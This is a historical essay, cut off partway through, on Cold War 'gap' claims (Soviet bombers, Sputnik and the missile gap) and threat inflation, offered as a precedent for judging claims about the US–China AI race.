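# Missile gaps, Sputnik and Japanese chips as precedents for the US–China AI race

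## What it means to say a country is falling behind

The "US–China AI race" refers to the competition between the two countries to build the most capable AI systems and use them in their economies and armed forces. Americans who discuss it often compare it to earlier contests over the Soviet satellite Sputnik, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, and Japanese memory chips in the 1980s. Each time, prominent people made a gap claim, meaning they warned that a rival was ahead of the United States, or soon would be, in a specific technology. Some gap claims were accurate and others were false alarms. At other times, American officials underestimated what a rival was building.

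The main episodes run as follows.

- 1954–1958: Air Force officers and senators warned that the Soviet Union was out-building the United States in long-range bombers. Sputnik, launched on 4 October 1957, extended the worry to rockets, science and schools.
- 1957–1961: Democratic politicians and Air Force intelligence predicted a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles.
- 1961–1983: The United States built up its own missile force, while its estimates of Soviet forces went on missing, and not always on the high side. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that American underestimates lasted far longer than the missile-gap scare had.
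- 1980–1987: American chip makers and officials warned that Japanese firms were taking the market for memory chips and might take computers next.
- 2017–2026: American politicians, officials and AI companies warned that China would overtake the United States in AI.

Fears of falling behind in technology were part of a recurring American worry about national decline. In *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1988) judged that the country had reached the peak of its fifth wave of "declinism" since the 1950s. Vietnam and the energy crisis had set off earlier waves.

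### The parts of a gap claim

Whether a country seems to be falling behind can depend on what is counted. The missile gap was about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the usual measure was share of the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard chip in which a computer holds the data it is working on.

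There is no agreed measure of whether a country is falling behind in AI. Some people compare frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date, and express the gap in months. Others compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone can download and run. Others compare compute, the processing power available to train and run models. A country can lead on one measure and trail on another, so a claim that does not specify the measure is nearly impossible to check.

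A claim that a country is behind needs a date as much as it needs a unit. Showing that a rival is ahead now takes different evidence from showing that it will be ahead in three years, and speakers easily confuse the two. Forecasts can also blur what a rival could build with what it probably will build. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, traces much of the missile-gap error to that second confusion: American agencies projected how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and the public debate treated the figure as a prediction.

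The most authoritative Cold War evidence came in the National Intelligence Estimate, or NIE, the joint written judgement of the US intelligence agencies, in which an agency may record its dissent. The estimates concerned physical objects that a camera could in principle find, but with software there is less to photograph. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings for the point that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and so frighten others into chasing them. This is less of a worry when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, because an American laboratory can then run the model and test it, which nobody in Washington could do with a Soviet missile.

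It also helps to know who is making the claim and what policy they want. Thielmann notes that the Air Force gained as an institution from high estimates of Soviet missiles, though he thinks its motives are hard to establish. Such an interest does not make a claim false, but it is a reason to look for a second count from someone without that interest. The policy may well be older than the claim. *Tech-Politik*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that officials, legislators and others had worked out nearly all the new bodies and programmes credited to Sputnik before the satellite flew. One can then ask whether the policy would close the gap in question, since better school physics, for example, would not change the number of missiles three years later, whatever its other merits.

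### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a country has 40 units of some weapon and adds 20 a year, while its rival has 10 and doubles its stock every year. These figures are made up.

| Year | Rival's stock | Country's stock | Rival's additions that year | Country's additions that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | – | – |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
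| 4 | 160 | 120 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 320 | 140 | 160 | 20 |

In year 3 the country still has more units than the rival, 100 to 80, but the rival is adding 40 a year to the country's 20 and has had faster percentage growth from the start. A senator who wants a larger budget and a president who does not can each quote a correct figure. A year later the rival leads on every measure, and someone who dismissed the matter in year 2, when the country still had twice as many units, looks foolish.

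All of this depends on the rival's stock doubling every year. To keep that up, the rival must add 160 units in year 5, sixteen times what it added in year 1, which requires factories, skilled workers and money. If its output levels off at 20 a year after year 2, it has 100 units in year 5 against the country's 140, and the difference stays at 40 permanently. If its stock grows by half each year instead of doubling, it overtakes in year 8 rather than year 4. An error in the opening count changes the result much less. A rival that started with 5 units and kept doubling would overtake in year 5, one year later.

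So the forecast depends most on the growth rate, which is also the hardest thing to observe. Suppose an analyst in year 1 has two counts of a rival's weapons, 10 in year 0 and 20 in year 1. These counts fit a rival that doubles its stock every year and will have 320 units in year 5 as well as they fit one that adds 10 a year and will have 60. To choose between them, the analyst has to judge the rival's intentions and factories, or else assume the worst case.

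### Honest error and threat inflation

Threat inflation means describing a danger as larger or nearer than the available evidence supports. The standard academic definition, from Thrall and Cramer's *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), is an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) reserves the term for people who exaggerate knowingly. When people sincerely believe the danger is massive and appeal to fear to get action, she calls it "threat emphasis". Her distinction matters morally, but applying it requires knowing what a speaker privately thought, and she concedes that we often don't. Claims of threat inflation in the broader sense can at least be checked against documents from the time.

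Overestimating a rival does not by itself make someone guilty of threat inflation. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany was building one. According to an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, so there was no such race. Yet the essay judges that the scientists were right to press on in 1942, given how little they could know. Scholars of the realist school, who explain foreign policy by the insecurity of states, think most supposed threat inflation happens this way. In their view, leaders plan for the worst because they cannot see a rival's intentions and being caught unprepared would be disastrous, and the exaggeration becomes visible only in hindsight.

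*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004) uses the Bush administration's argument for invading Iraq to show how threat inflation can be distinguished from "ordinary conservatism" without hindsight. It gives four signs, any one of which is enough. The first is a claim outside the range that disinterested experts would find plausible, and the second is a pattern of worst-case assertions across largely unrelated questions. The third is holding reassuring intelligence to a higher standard than alarming intelligence. The fourth is circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraqi weapons from Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions and also cited the weapons as evidence of those intentions. The worst-case pattern is the most useful for judging gap claims, because an honest analyst who is unsure about a rival's factories, engineers and missile accuracy should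 sometimes underestimate them.

True statements can exaggerate a threat by leaving out how likely it is. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, compares this to warning a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, with true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. A forecast that a rival "could" have 320 units exaggerates in the same way if it omits how likely the doubling is.

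People who benefit from saying their country is behind may also sincerely believe it. Psychologists have found that people interpret ambiguous facts to fit their expectations and hold on to beliefs they have acted on. Snyder's *Myths of Empire*, a study of why great powers over-expanded, describes interest groups that justified their separate programmes as necessary for national survival and often came to believe it. Snyder writes about conquest, but the same mechanism applies to a military service or a firm that has spent years asking for money to match a rival.

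The Cato chapter goes further and argues that deliberate deception is the main cause of national errors about threats, and that scholars too readily blame misperception because it is more polite. This is hard to show in individual cases because it depends on private motives, but conduct is easier to examine. Someone who made an honest mistake should lower the estimate when better evidence arrives, so a speaker who keeps repeating the old figure gives more reason to suspect deception.

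### Why gap claims win allies in both parties

Claims that a country is falling behind are useful in Congress because they can justify many other aims. The clearest case is the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Senators had tried for years to send federal money to schools, but their bills kept failing in the House. Stewart McClure, clerk of the Senate committee in charge, told the Senate Historical Office that opponents relied on "Reds, race, and religion", meaning fear of socialism and federal control, fights over segregation, and suspicion of aid to Catholic schools. After Sputnik, he wrote to his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, that the satellite was their chance. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center also credits McClure with the idea of promoting the bill as a defence measure. The Eisenhower administration drafted a similar bill, and the committee combined the two. McClure thought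 the title was "God-awful" because education had little to do with defence, but he also thought it made the bill hard to attack.

Rosenberg finds the same pattern in recent laws about China. Representative Ted Yoho, a Republican who had run for Congress to abolish foreign aid, backed a 2018 law creating a new agency for development finance, and said his change of mind was "all about China". He did not object to colleagues supporting the agency for humanitarian reasons. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories and research, passed with votes from both parties after its sponsors argued that the country was at risk of falling behind. Members of such a cross-party coalition need to agree only on the rival. One may want factory jobs at home, another protection from imports, and a third a larger research budget.

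The party out of power can also use the claim that the country is falling behind to attack the president. Underestimating a danger usually hurts a politician more than overestimating it, though there are exceptions. In 2012 Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the country's biggest geopolitical threat, and the exchange hurt Romney.

Few people have an equally strong reason to argue that a threat is exaggerated. The Cato Institute chapter explains this with the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. A new weapon brings large gains to one service, a few contractors and the districts where they build it, while its cost is spread over all taxpayers, none of whom loses enough to make studying the rival's missile programme worthwhile. If this is right, claims about a threat should get more scrutiny when a policy also imposes large losses on a small group. A tariff on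 imported memory chips, for instance, helps chip makers but raises costs for computer makers, who then have a financial reason to check whether the alarm is justified.

These coalitions can be fragile. Rosenberg cites research finding that an outside threat sometimes raised a president's approval for only a week or two. The rhetoric is harder to withdraw. Harry Truman won aid for Greece and Turkey in 1947 by warning about global communism. Republicans then used the same argument to demand money for the Chinese Nationalists, which he approved in 1948 although he expected it to be wasted.

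### Four questions for each episode

Four questions need separate answers: what people claimed, what was true at the time (so far as later counts can establish it), what Congress and the president enacted, and what corrected the record. A law or programme can be useful or wasteful whether or not the claim that led to it was accurate.

Policy can also change the outcome that a claim predicted. Huntington thought this happened regularly, writing that prophets of decline "play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting" (quoted in Phenomenal World's *Histories of Decline*, 2026). If he was right, a gap that never opened is weak evidence that the warning was mistaken. Whether the forecast was right depends on the rival's actual output. If the country in the invented example still leads in year 5 and the rival has 60 units, the forecast of 320 was wrong. If the rival does have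 320, and the country has 340 because the warning led it to triple its output, the forecast was right and the warning kept the country ahead.

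## Soviet bombers and Sputnik, 1954–1958

The Soviet Union displayed a new long-range jet bomber at a parade in 1954 and launched a satellite in 1957. Both were real, and both surprised most Americans. American officials could not tell from the parade or the launch how many more bombers or rockets there were, how fast Soviet factories were working or what Soviet leaders meant to build next, so they had to guess.

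### Ten bombers over Moscow

In 1953 an American military attaché spotted a Soviet Myasishchev M-4 bomber, which Western air forces called the Bison, at an airfield south of Moscow. A single Bison flew over the May Day parade in 1954. It had four jet engines and appeared to match the American B-52, which was just entering production. That summer *US News & World Report* ran the headline "Is Russia Winning the Arms Race?"

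Alarm inside the government grew the following spring. *NSC Briefing* (1955), a note for the National Security Council dated 27 April, sets out the Air Force's reasoning. Observers in Moscow had counted as many as ten Bisons in formation at rehearsals for that year's parade. Because some of any bomber fleet is always out of action, the Air Force inferred from ten in the air that at least 17 existed. It reasoned that for the factory to have built 17 by April, production must have started in August 1954, about a year earlier than American analysts had believed. From that start date, it projected that output would reach 13 aircraft a month and that the total would reach 247 by the end of 1957. The previous estimate had been 50 in service by mid-1957.

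*The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official CIA history of these estimates, says the observers had probably seen every Bison there was. The Air Force's opening count was therefore too high by about seven. Its projection for the end of 1957 was too high by at least about 150, since the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. Most of the error came from assuming that the factory would move to mass production, which nobody had seen happen.

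In April 1955 the Air Force projected 247 Bisons from an accurate count of ten. Retellings of the "bomber gap" usually start three months later, at the Aviation Day display in July, when the same ten Bisons flew around the reviewing stand in different formations and foreign observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts made the usual allowance for grounded aircraft and concluded that the Soviet Union might have 40, so the deception made the earlier error worse.

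By March 1956 the intelligence agencies were also counting a second heavy bomber, the propeller-driven Bear. In a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet ability to attack the United States, they forecast that the two fleets together would grow from about 75 aircraft to 700 in three and a half years.

| Date of estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 1954 | About 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959 |
| April 1955 (Air Force) | 247 Bisons by the end of 1957 |
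| March 1956 | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1959 |
| Later count | Fewer than 100 Bisons in total; never more than 150 heavy bombers of both types in service, plus about 50 tankers |

The 1954 forecast rested on the least information and was the closest.

The 1956 estimate called its evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary" and explained that it relied partly on the analysts' own judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. It added that the analysts could not say with confidence that the Soviet Union would have these forces in 1959. It also warned that Soviet leaders might upset the forecast by putting their effort into missiles instead, which they had done by the late 1950s.

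In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's military analysis, Garthoff writes that the agencies made the mistake because they knew too little about current Soviet aircraft development and misjudged what forces the Soviet military would need in future. The Bison also fell short of Soviet expectations. According to the April 1955 briefing, it could fly from Siberia to an arc between Santa Barbara and Duluth and return without refuelling. Its real range was about 8,000 kilometres, too short for a return trip to most of the United States, and the Soviet air force turned many Bisons into tankers.

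The agencies' other errors in the same years suggest that this was mostly not threat inflation. Kaufmann treats consistent worst-case estimates as a sign of inflation, but the agencies erred in both directions. They overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine fleet, and in 1954 they expected the Soviet Union to have 850 aerial tankers by 1959, though it never acquired more than about 70. They underestimated the medium-bomber force, the size of the Soviet army in the early 1950s and the growth of military spending. Still, Garthoff describes a habit of leaning toward the worst plausible case, because analysts thought an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only lead to more military preparation than necessary.

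### The Symington hearings and the first U-2 photographs

Few of these doubts reached the public. In April 1956 Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, opened Senate hearings on American airpower. His subcommittee of three Democrats and two Republicans heard 100 witnesses. Its members included Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, where Boeing built B-52s.

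The Symington subcommittee found that the Soviet Union already had more heavy jet bombers than the United States and was building them faster (*The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1957). Unless plans changed, it concluded, the Soviet long-range air force would be the stronger one by 1958–60. It also found that the Air Force's chief of staff had asked for six more bomber wings, or about 300 B-52s, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had held up the request for months.

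But according to the same findings, the United States had several times as many medium jet bombers as the Soviet Union. These could reach Soviet targets from overseas bases, so comparing only heavy bombers left out most of the American force.

The senators were also fighting over the budget. Defence spending had fallen from $43.7 billion in 1953 to $35.5 billion in 1955, and the administration was holding it near $35 billion. The heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force wanted about $48 billion for 1958. The subcommittee objected to setting a spending ceiling first and then sizing the forces to fit it, and a Soviet lead in bombers was a good argument against the ceiling. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than Eisenhower requested, mainly to buy B-52s faster.

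Eisenhower doubted the gap but could not disprove it. Two years earlier, worried by the first Bisons, he had asked his science advisers how to reduce the risk of a surprise attack. One result was the U-2, a light spy plane that could fly above 70,000 feet, out of reach of Soviet fighters. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, Lockheed built the first 20 for just under $19 million. That is about a fiftieth of the amount Congress added to the Air Force budget in 1956.

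The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission* dates the first U-2 flight over the Soviet Union to 4 July 1956. The CIA flew four more missions there within a week. The flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases. The Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers by then, but the pictures showed none at any of the nine bases. Once it had these pictures, the White House turned down further Air Force requests for B-52s to "catch up".

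The official forecasts still did not come down to roughly the right level until 1958. Finding nine bases empty did not rule out bombers elsewhere, and Eisenhower had halted the flights on 10 July after Soviet radar tracked them and Moscow protested. Secrecy also delayed the correction, because the CIA's security office let so few people see the photographs that many of the analysts who wrote about Soviet forces never saw them. The forecasts came down partly because of CIA studies of aircraft factories and partly because time passed without the expected bombers turning up in Soviet units, as Howard Stoertz, who in 1956 joined the staff that drafted the estimates, recalled in *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1986).

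In November 1956 the CIA gave Congress lower figures for Bison production without explaining where they came from. Some members suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, while others suspected that the White House had lowered the new ones to save money. Nobody could address these suspicions without revealing the U-2. Symington's findings, released a few months later, still put the Soviet Union ahead in heavy bombers.

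The subcommittee was closer to the truth about missiles. Witnesses had told it that the Soviet Union at least matched the United States in long-range ballistic missiles and had fired them farther. In August 1957 the Soviet Union became the first country to test an ICBM successfully.

### What Sputnik proved

The same type of rocket carried Sputnik 1 into orbit on 4 October 1957. The satellite was a 184-pound (83-kilogram) metal sphere that did little except send out radio beeps. The satellite the United States was preparing weighed 21.5 pounds. A month later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed about half a ton and carried a dog.

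Sputnik's weight was the alarming part, because it showed how powerful the Soviet rocket must be. American rockets of the time produced about 150,000 pounds of thrust, and American officials supposed that the Soviet rocket, the R-7, produced perhaps 200,000. It actually produced close to a million.

Reaching orbit takes a speed of about 17,500 miles an hour, slightly more than a warhead needs to travel from the Soviet Union to the United States. A country that could launch Sputnik could therefore fire a heavy object at North America. Foreigners had only the Soviet news agency's word that the August missile test had taken place, but anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik.

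Thrust was partly a sign of Soviet weakness, however. Soviet engineers had designed the R-7 to carry a hydrogen bomb weighing several tons. American engineers expected to have much lighter bombs, so they could plan on smaller rockets. The extra thrust gave the Soviet Union a large advantage in space but a much smaller one in war.

The launch also did not show that the R-7 could hit a target. If a rocket is slightly too fast when its engines stop, a satellite goes into a slightly different orbit, which is acceptable. On an intercontinental missile flight, a speed error of one foot per second can move the point of impact by about a mile. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his missiles could hit a fly at any distance, but later admitted that pinpoint accuracy had been "difficult to achieve".

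A warhead must also survive the heat of re-entry. Sputnik did not have to, and it burned up when it fell out of orbit in January 1958. The dummy warhead on the August test flight had broken apart on its way down. A single launch did not show how many rockets the Soviet Union had or could build. The R-7 was a poor weapon to build in large numbers, since it needed an enormous launch pad and hours of fuelling, during which an enemy could bomb it.

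### Why the United States came second

The United States could probably have launched a satellite a year before Sputnik. In September 1956 an Army team under Wernher von Braun fired a Jupiter-C rocket more than 3,000 miles. With a working top stage, it might have put a small satellite into orbit, but the Pentagon had told the team not to try.

In 1955 the administration had instead chosen Vanguard, a Navy project that was part of an international year of scientific research and used a new rocket with fewer links to weapons. Rivalry between the Army and the Air Force also worked against von Braun's team. Eisenhower had a secret reason for preferring a scientific satellite: he wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from space one day, and he hoped that a harmless satellite would first establish that any country could fly over any other at that height. Sputnik set that precedent for him. Four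 days after the launch, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the Russians might have unintentionally done the United States a good turn.

The Soviet Union reached orbit first partly because it was ahead in large rockets and partly because the American government had cared little about being first. Officials had underestimated how much reaching orbit first would affect opinion at home and abroad.

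Eisenhower was less surprised than the public. His government had intelligence that a Soviet launch was near, and U-2 flights had given him some idea of Soviet forces. On 9 October he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota". He could not explain why he was confident, and many people took him to be complacent. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) points out that he was heavily attacked for playing down the bomber gap, Sputnik and later the missile gap, and that he was also trying to avoid budget deficits. He therefore had a policy interest in low estimates of Soviet strength, just as the Air Force had one in high estimates, though his happened to be closer to the facts.

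### How Americans reacted

Politicians, soldiers and writers treated the launch of Sputnik as a disaster. James Gavin, an Army general, called it "a technological Pearl Harbor", and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought it had made the United States a second-rate power. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, however, dismissed the satellite as a "hunk of iron almost anybody could launch". His remark looked foolish on 6 December, when the rocket carrying the first Vanguard satellite blew up on live television. An Army rocket put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958.

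Within two weeks of Sputnik, an aide advised Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, that the issue could unite his party, wreck the Republicans and make him president. Johnson began hearings in November. Some Republicans were also alarmed, including Gerald Ford, then a congressman from Michigan, who said that no part of the country could be isolationist when a warhead might arrive from space within minutes.

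Ordinary Americans seem to have been calmer. The political analyst Samuel Lubell, who studied public opinion on Sputnik, found "no evidence at all of any panic or hysteria". Eisenhower's approval rating fell that winter and later recovered, but the country was also entering a recession and had just been through the confrontation over school desegregation in Little Rock, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the satellite. The shock in 1957 was much stronger in Washington and the press than among the public, although the phrase "Sputnik moment", which commentators used again in 2025 for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, suggests a shock to the whole nation.

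By 1958 Eisenhower had publicly conceded that the Soviet Union had moved ahead in space and might gain prestige or even a military advantage from its lead. He also asked Americans to look hard at what their schools taught.

### The new agencies and the education act

In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run research that did not belong to any one service, including early work on space and missile defence. On 29 July Eisenhower signed the law that created the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which took over civilian spaceflight. Congress gave the National Science Foundation $134 million for 1959, almost $100 million more than the year before.

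The National Defense Education Act followed in September and provided about $1 billion over four years. College students could borrow at 3 per cent interest, and those who became schoolteachers did not have to repay the whole loan. States received money for laboratories and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. The act also funded graduate fellowships and the testing and advising of able pupils. The original bills had included undergraduate scholarships, but the House removed them.

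The final version passed the House by 212 votes to 85 and the Senate by 66 to 15. Both parties were divided. The Republican Barry Goldwater opposed the bill as the start of federal control over schools, while Strom Thurmond, then a Democrat, thought much of it had nothing to do with defence. Congress required anyone who took the money to sign a statement that they did not believe in overthrowing the government, and more than 150 colleges and universities protested.

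All this went through in less than a year because so much of it was ready. CSIS found that nearly all the measures predated the satellite. NASA absorbed an aeronautics agency that had existed since 1915. On the day Sputnik first orbited, the Senate clerk Stewart McClure sent his chairman a memo telling him to use it to advance the education bill, according to the U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act*. McClure cannot have waited for an analysis of Soviet schools. Scientists had also been complaining for some time that schools taught how household appliances work, which the historian John Rudolph calls "refrigerator physics", according to Astronomy magazine. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began writing a replacement course in 1956.

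Sputnik and the ICBM test also led the US government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the missile gap. Accounts that celebrate the student loans tend to leave out these programmes, although the same alarm prompted both.

### What the education money achieved

In 2005 the White House asked a federally funded institute to review the education act. In the resulting report, *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) studied four of the act's ten main parts: the loans, the aid for school science and languages, the fellowships and the guidance programme. They concluded that the four contributed to general upward trends while they were in force and helped students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college.

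"Contributed to upward trends" is a weak finding. More Americans were going to college throughout these years anyway, because incomes were rising and, in the 1960s, a large generation was reaching 18. Measuring the act's effect would require comparing students who could get its money with similar students who could not.

Research on astronomers shows that the timing can easily mislead. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026), which traces researchers' first and last publications, counts 197 people who published only in 1960, 391 who published only in 1961 and 195 who published only in 1962. The study suggests that the 1961 jump, which came entirely from doctoral students, may reflect the National Defense Education Act. But a programme that kept funding fellowships should not have an effect that lasts only one year, and the National Research Council's *Career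 Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) covers fellows from throughout the following decade. The sharp rise in new astronomers began in 1955, two years before Sputnik and three before the act, around the time that the US and Soviet governments announced plans to launch satellites.

Better evidence that federal money in general produces scientists comes from later years. Cook, Ghose and Khmelnitskaya, in *Federal Research Funding and STEM Education*, compared colleges, fields of study and years between 1971 and 2016 to separate the effect of research grants from other growth. They estimate that the grants accounted for 27.4 per cent of doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 14.7 per cent of undergraduate degrees in those subjects. The grants funded research, whereas the act mostly paid for students and school equipment, so the figures show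 only that the act plausibly had some effect.

Some of the act's consequences had little to do with the Soviet Union. Rose (2016), in *The Public Policy Roots of Women's Increasing College Degree Attainment*, argues that the 1958 loans and the Higher Education Act of 1965 help explain why the share of women with degrees began to rise before the feminist legislation of the 1970s. The loan programme continued under other names until 2017, a quarter of a century after the Soviet Union dissolved.

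### What the space money achieved

NASA's budget grew from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent of federal spending. Most of this growth followed John Kennedy's decision in May 1961 to send astronauts to the Moon, so it was only an indirect consequence of Sputnik. The number of people working for NASA's contractors rose from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965.

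NASA was in a hurry and hired firms that were already good at the work. Those firms might have grown without its money, so comparing the places that won contracts with those that did not would not show how much growth the spending caused. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used the CIA's declassified estimates of Soviet space technology to list the technologies a country needed to get into space. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for the industries and counties already working on them. This let them identify likely recipients of NASA contracts without relying on NASA's own view of which American firms had a future. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992 and compared the industries likely to receive contracts with the others before and after the space race began.

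Employment, output and capital in the favoured industries rose by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others, the economists said in the American Economic Association interview *Technological spillovers* (2025). But the firms did not become noticeably more productive, and the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Each dollar of NASA spending raised output by about 30 cents. The usual range for government spending is 60 to 80 cents, according to *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes*, an account of the work from Kantor's employer, Florida State University. Even in the 1980s and early 1990s, the effects were not much larger than in the 1960s.

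Kantor's explanation is that the Moon programme mainly combined and sped up existing ideas. This fits how the programme spent its money, since universities employed only 1.7 per cent of the people working for NASA in 1965.

Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023), an earlier version of the study, lists some of its omissions: NASA's own laboratories, the university research NASA funded, benefits to other countries and everything beyond manufacturing. Weather forecasts and satellite communications therefore count for little or nothing. The study still undermines the common claim that the space race paid for itself by making the whole economy more inventive. Whalley suggests judging such a programme by how much people value the mission itself, in this case landing on the Moon.

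No comparable estimate exists for ARPA, whose best-known product is the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. The agency was created in response to Sputnik, but the network went into service in 1969 and had nothing to do with catching up with Soviet rockets. *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969* places the network within the steep rise in federal research spending after Sputnik, a period that scientists later called a golden age.

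### Whether good results vindicate the alarm

People who want a new "Sputnik moment" usually have the loans, the laboratories and the ARPANET in mind. These are reasons to be glad that Congress acted, but they have no bearing on whether the United States was behind, which depended on Soviet bombers and rockets. The B-52 also proved useful long after the 1950s, and the Air Force has used it in several wars and still flies it seventy years later. But the forecast of 700 Soviet bombers that helped justify its funding was too high by more than 500.

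Sputnik is a harder case because part of the alarm was justified. The Soviet Union did lead in heavy rockets, and for a while it kept reaching milestones in space first, including putting a person into orbit in 1961. But people were wrong to infer from its large rockets that it had a large missile force, or that Soviet science and schools were better in general.

Another defence of the alarm is that it helped pass laws that Congress should have passed anyway. Without Sputnik, the education bill would probably have failed in the House in 1958, as its predecessors had. But seven years later Congress passed a much broader programme of aid to schools and colleges without a similar scare, helped by Johnson's landslide and large Democratic majorities. On that evidence, Sputnik brought federal student aid forward by several years, which benefited a few hundred thousand students.

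But the defence has to account for the harms too. The fear that got the loans through Congress also produced the loyalty statement and a dozen weapons programmes at once, and it made voters readier to believe the next claim about Soviet strength. The people who raised the alarm could not choose in advance which of its consequences would last. McClure got some of the money he wanted for schools, while Symington had wanted more bombers and, after the bomber gap disappeared, was warning about missiles by 1958.

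## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The intelligence agencies gave up most of their bomber forecasts in 1958, but by then they were predicting a large Soviet missile force. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to have between 50 and 200 ICBMs ready to fire by the middle of 1961, but it had only four.

### The Gaither report

In the spring of 1957 the Eisenhower administration asked a panel of outside experts whether it should build shelters against nuclear fallout. H. Rowan Gaither led the panel until he fell ill that September. He was a lawyer who chaired the board of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. More than 90 people took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The panel soon moved on to the larger question of whether the United States could still deter a Soviet attack.

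The group, formally the Security Resources Panel (1957), reported on 7 November, five weeks after Sputnik. It worried most about the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers. The bombers stood unprotected on their airfields, and a missile attack would leave them only minutes to take off. The panel thought Soviet ICBMs might make SAC "almost completely vulnerable" by 1959.

The Gaither Report recommended keeping bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes, spreading them over more airfields and building shelters for them. It also called for increasing the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and that of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240. The most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and fallout shelters and better air defences another $25 billion. The $44 billion total exceeded the annual defence budget, then $38 billion.

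The panel admitted that the government had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and some of its own reasoning relied on suspicion instead. It wrote that it had found no evidence to refute the conclusion that Soviet intentions were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on anyone with a more reassuring view. It also noticed that Soviet factories had recently built few long-range bombers, and inferred that the effort was going into missiles. That was correct, but it didn't show how many missiles there would be.

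Eisenhower's National Security Council responded to the Gaither report in January 1958 by ordering a year of further studies. The report was secret, but the *Washington Post* had already described it under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival", and Stuart Symington pressed for its release. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the Air Force favoured dispersing bombers and keeping some in the air, which strengthened the case for more and newer aircraft. It resisted the concrete shelters the report proposed, which might have weakened that case.

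### Where the figure of 500 came from

A month after the Gaither report, the intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype missiles ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Before the Soviet tests, they had expected this in 1960 or 1961, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). They judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after the first 10, and 500 after two or at most three years.

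On that timetable the 500 would have been ready by mid-1962 at the latest. The later count for mid-1962 is 38.

The agencies had no sign of a Soviet plan for 500 missiles. According to a footnote, they had "arbitrarily defined" 500 as a substantial force and then worked out how soon Soviet industry could build one. Kaplan attributes the number to Air Force intelligence, which had earlier expected 500 Soviet long-range bombers and kept the figure when it replaced bombers with missiles in its forecasts. He may be right, though the main bomber forecast of 1956 was for 700 aircraft.

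The United States planned to have 24 Atlas ICBMs ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The gap in public debate came from comparing this budgeted and scheduled programme with the most missiles that Soviet factories might produce.

### The missing tests

By the summer of 1958 American radar and listening posts had detected only six Soviet ICBM test flights, none of them recent. Six tests would have been too few for an army to rely on the missile.

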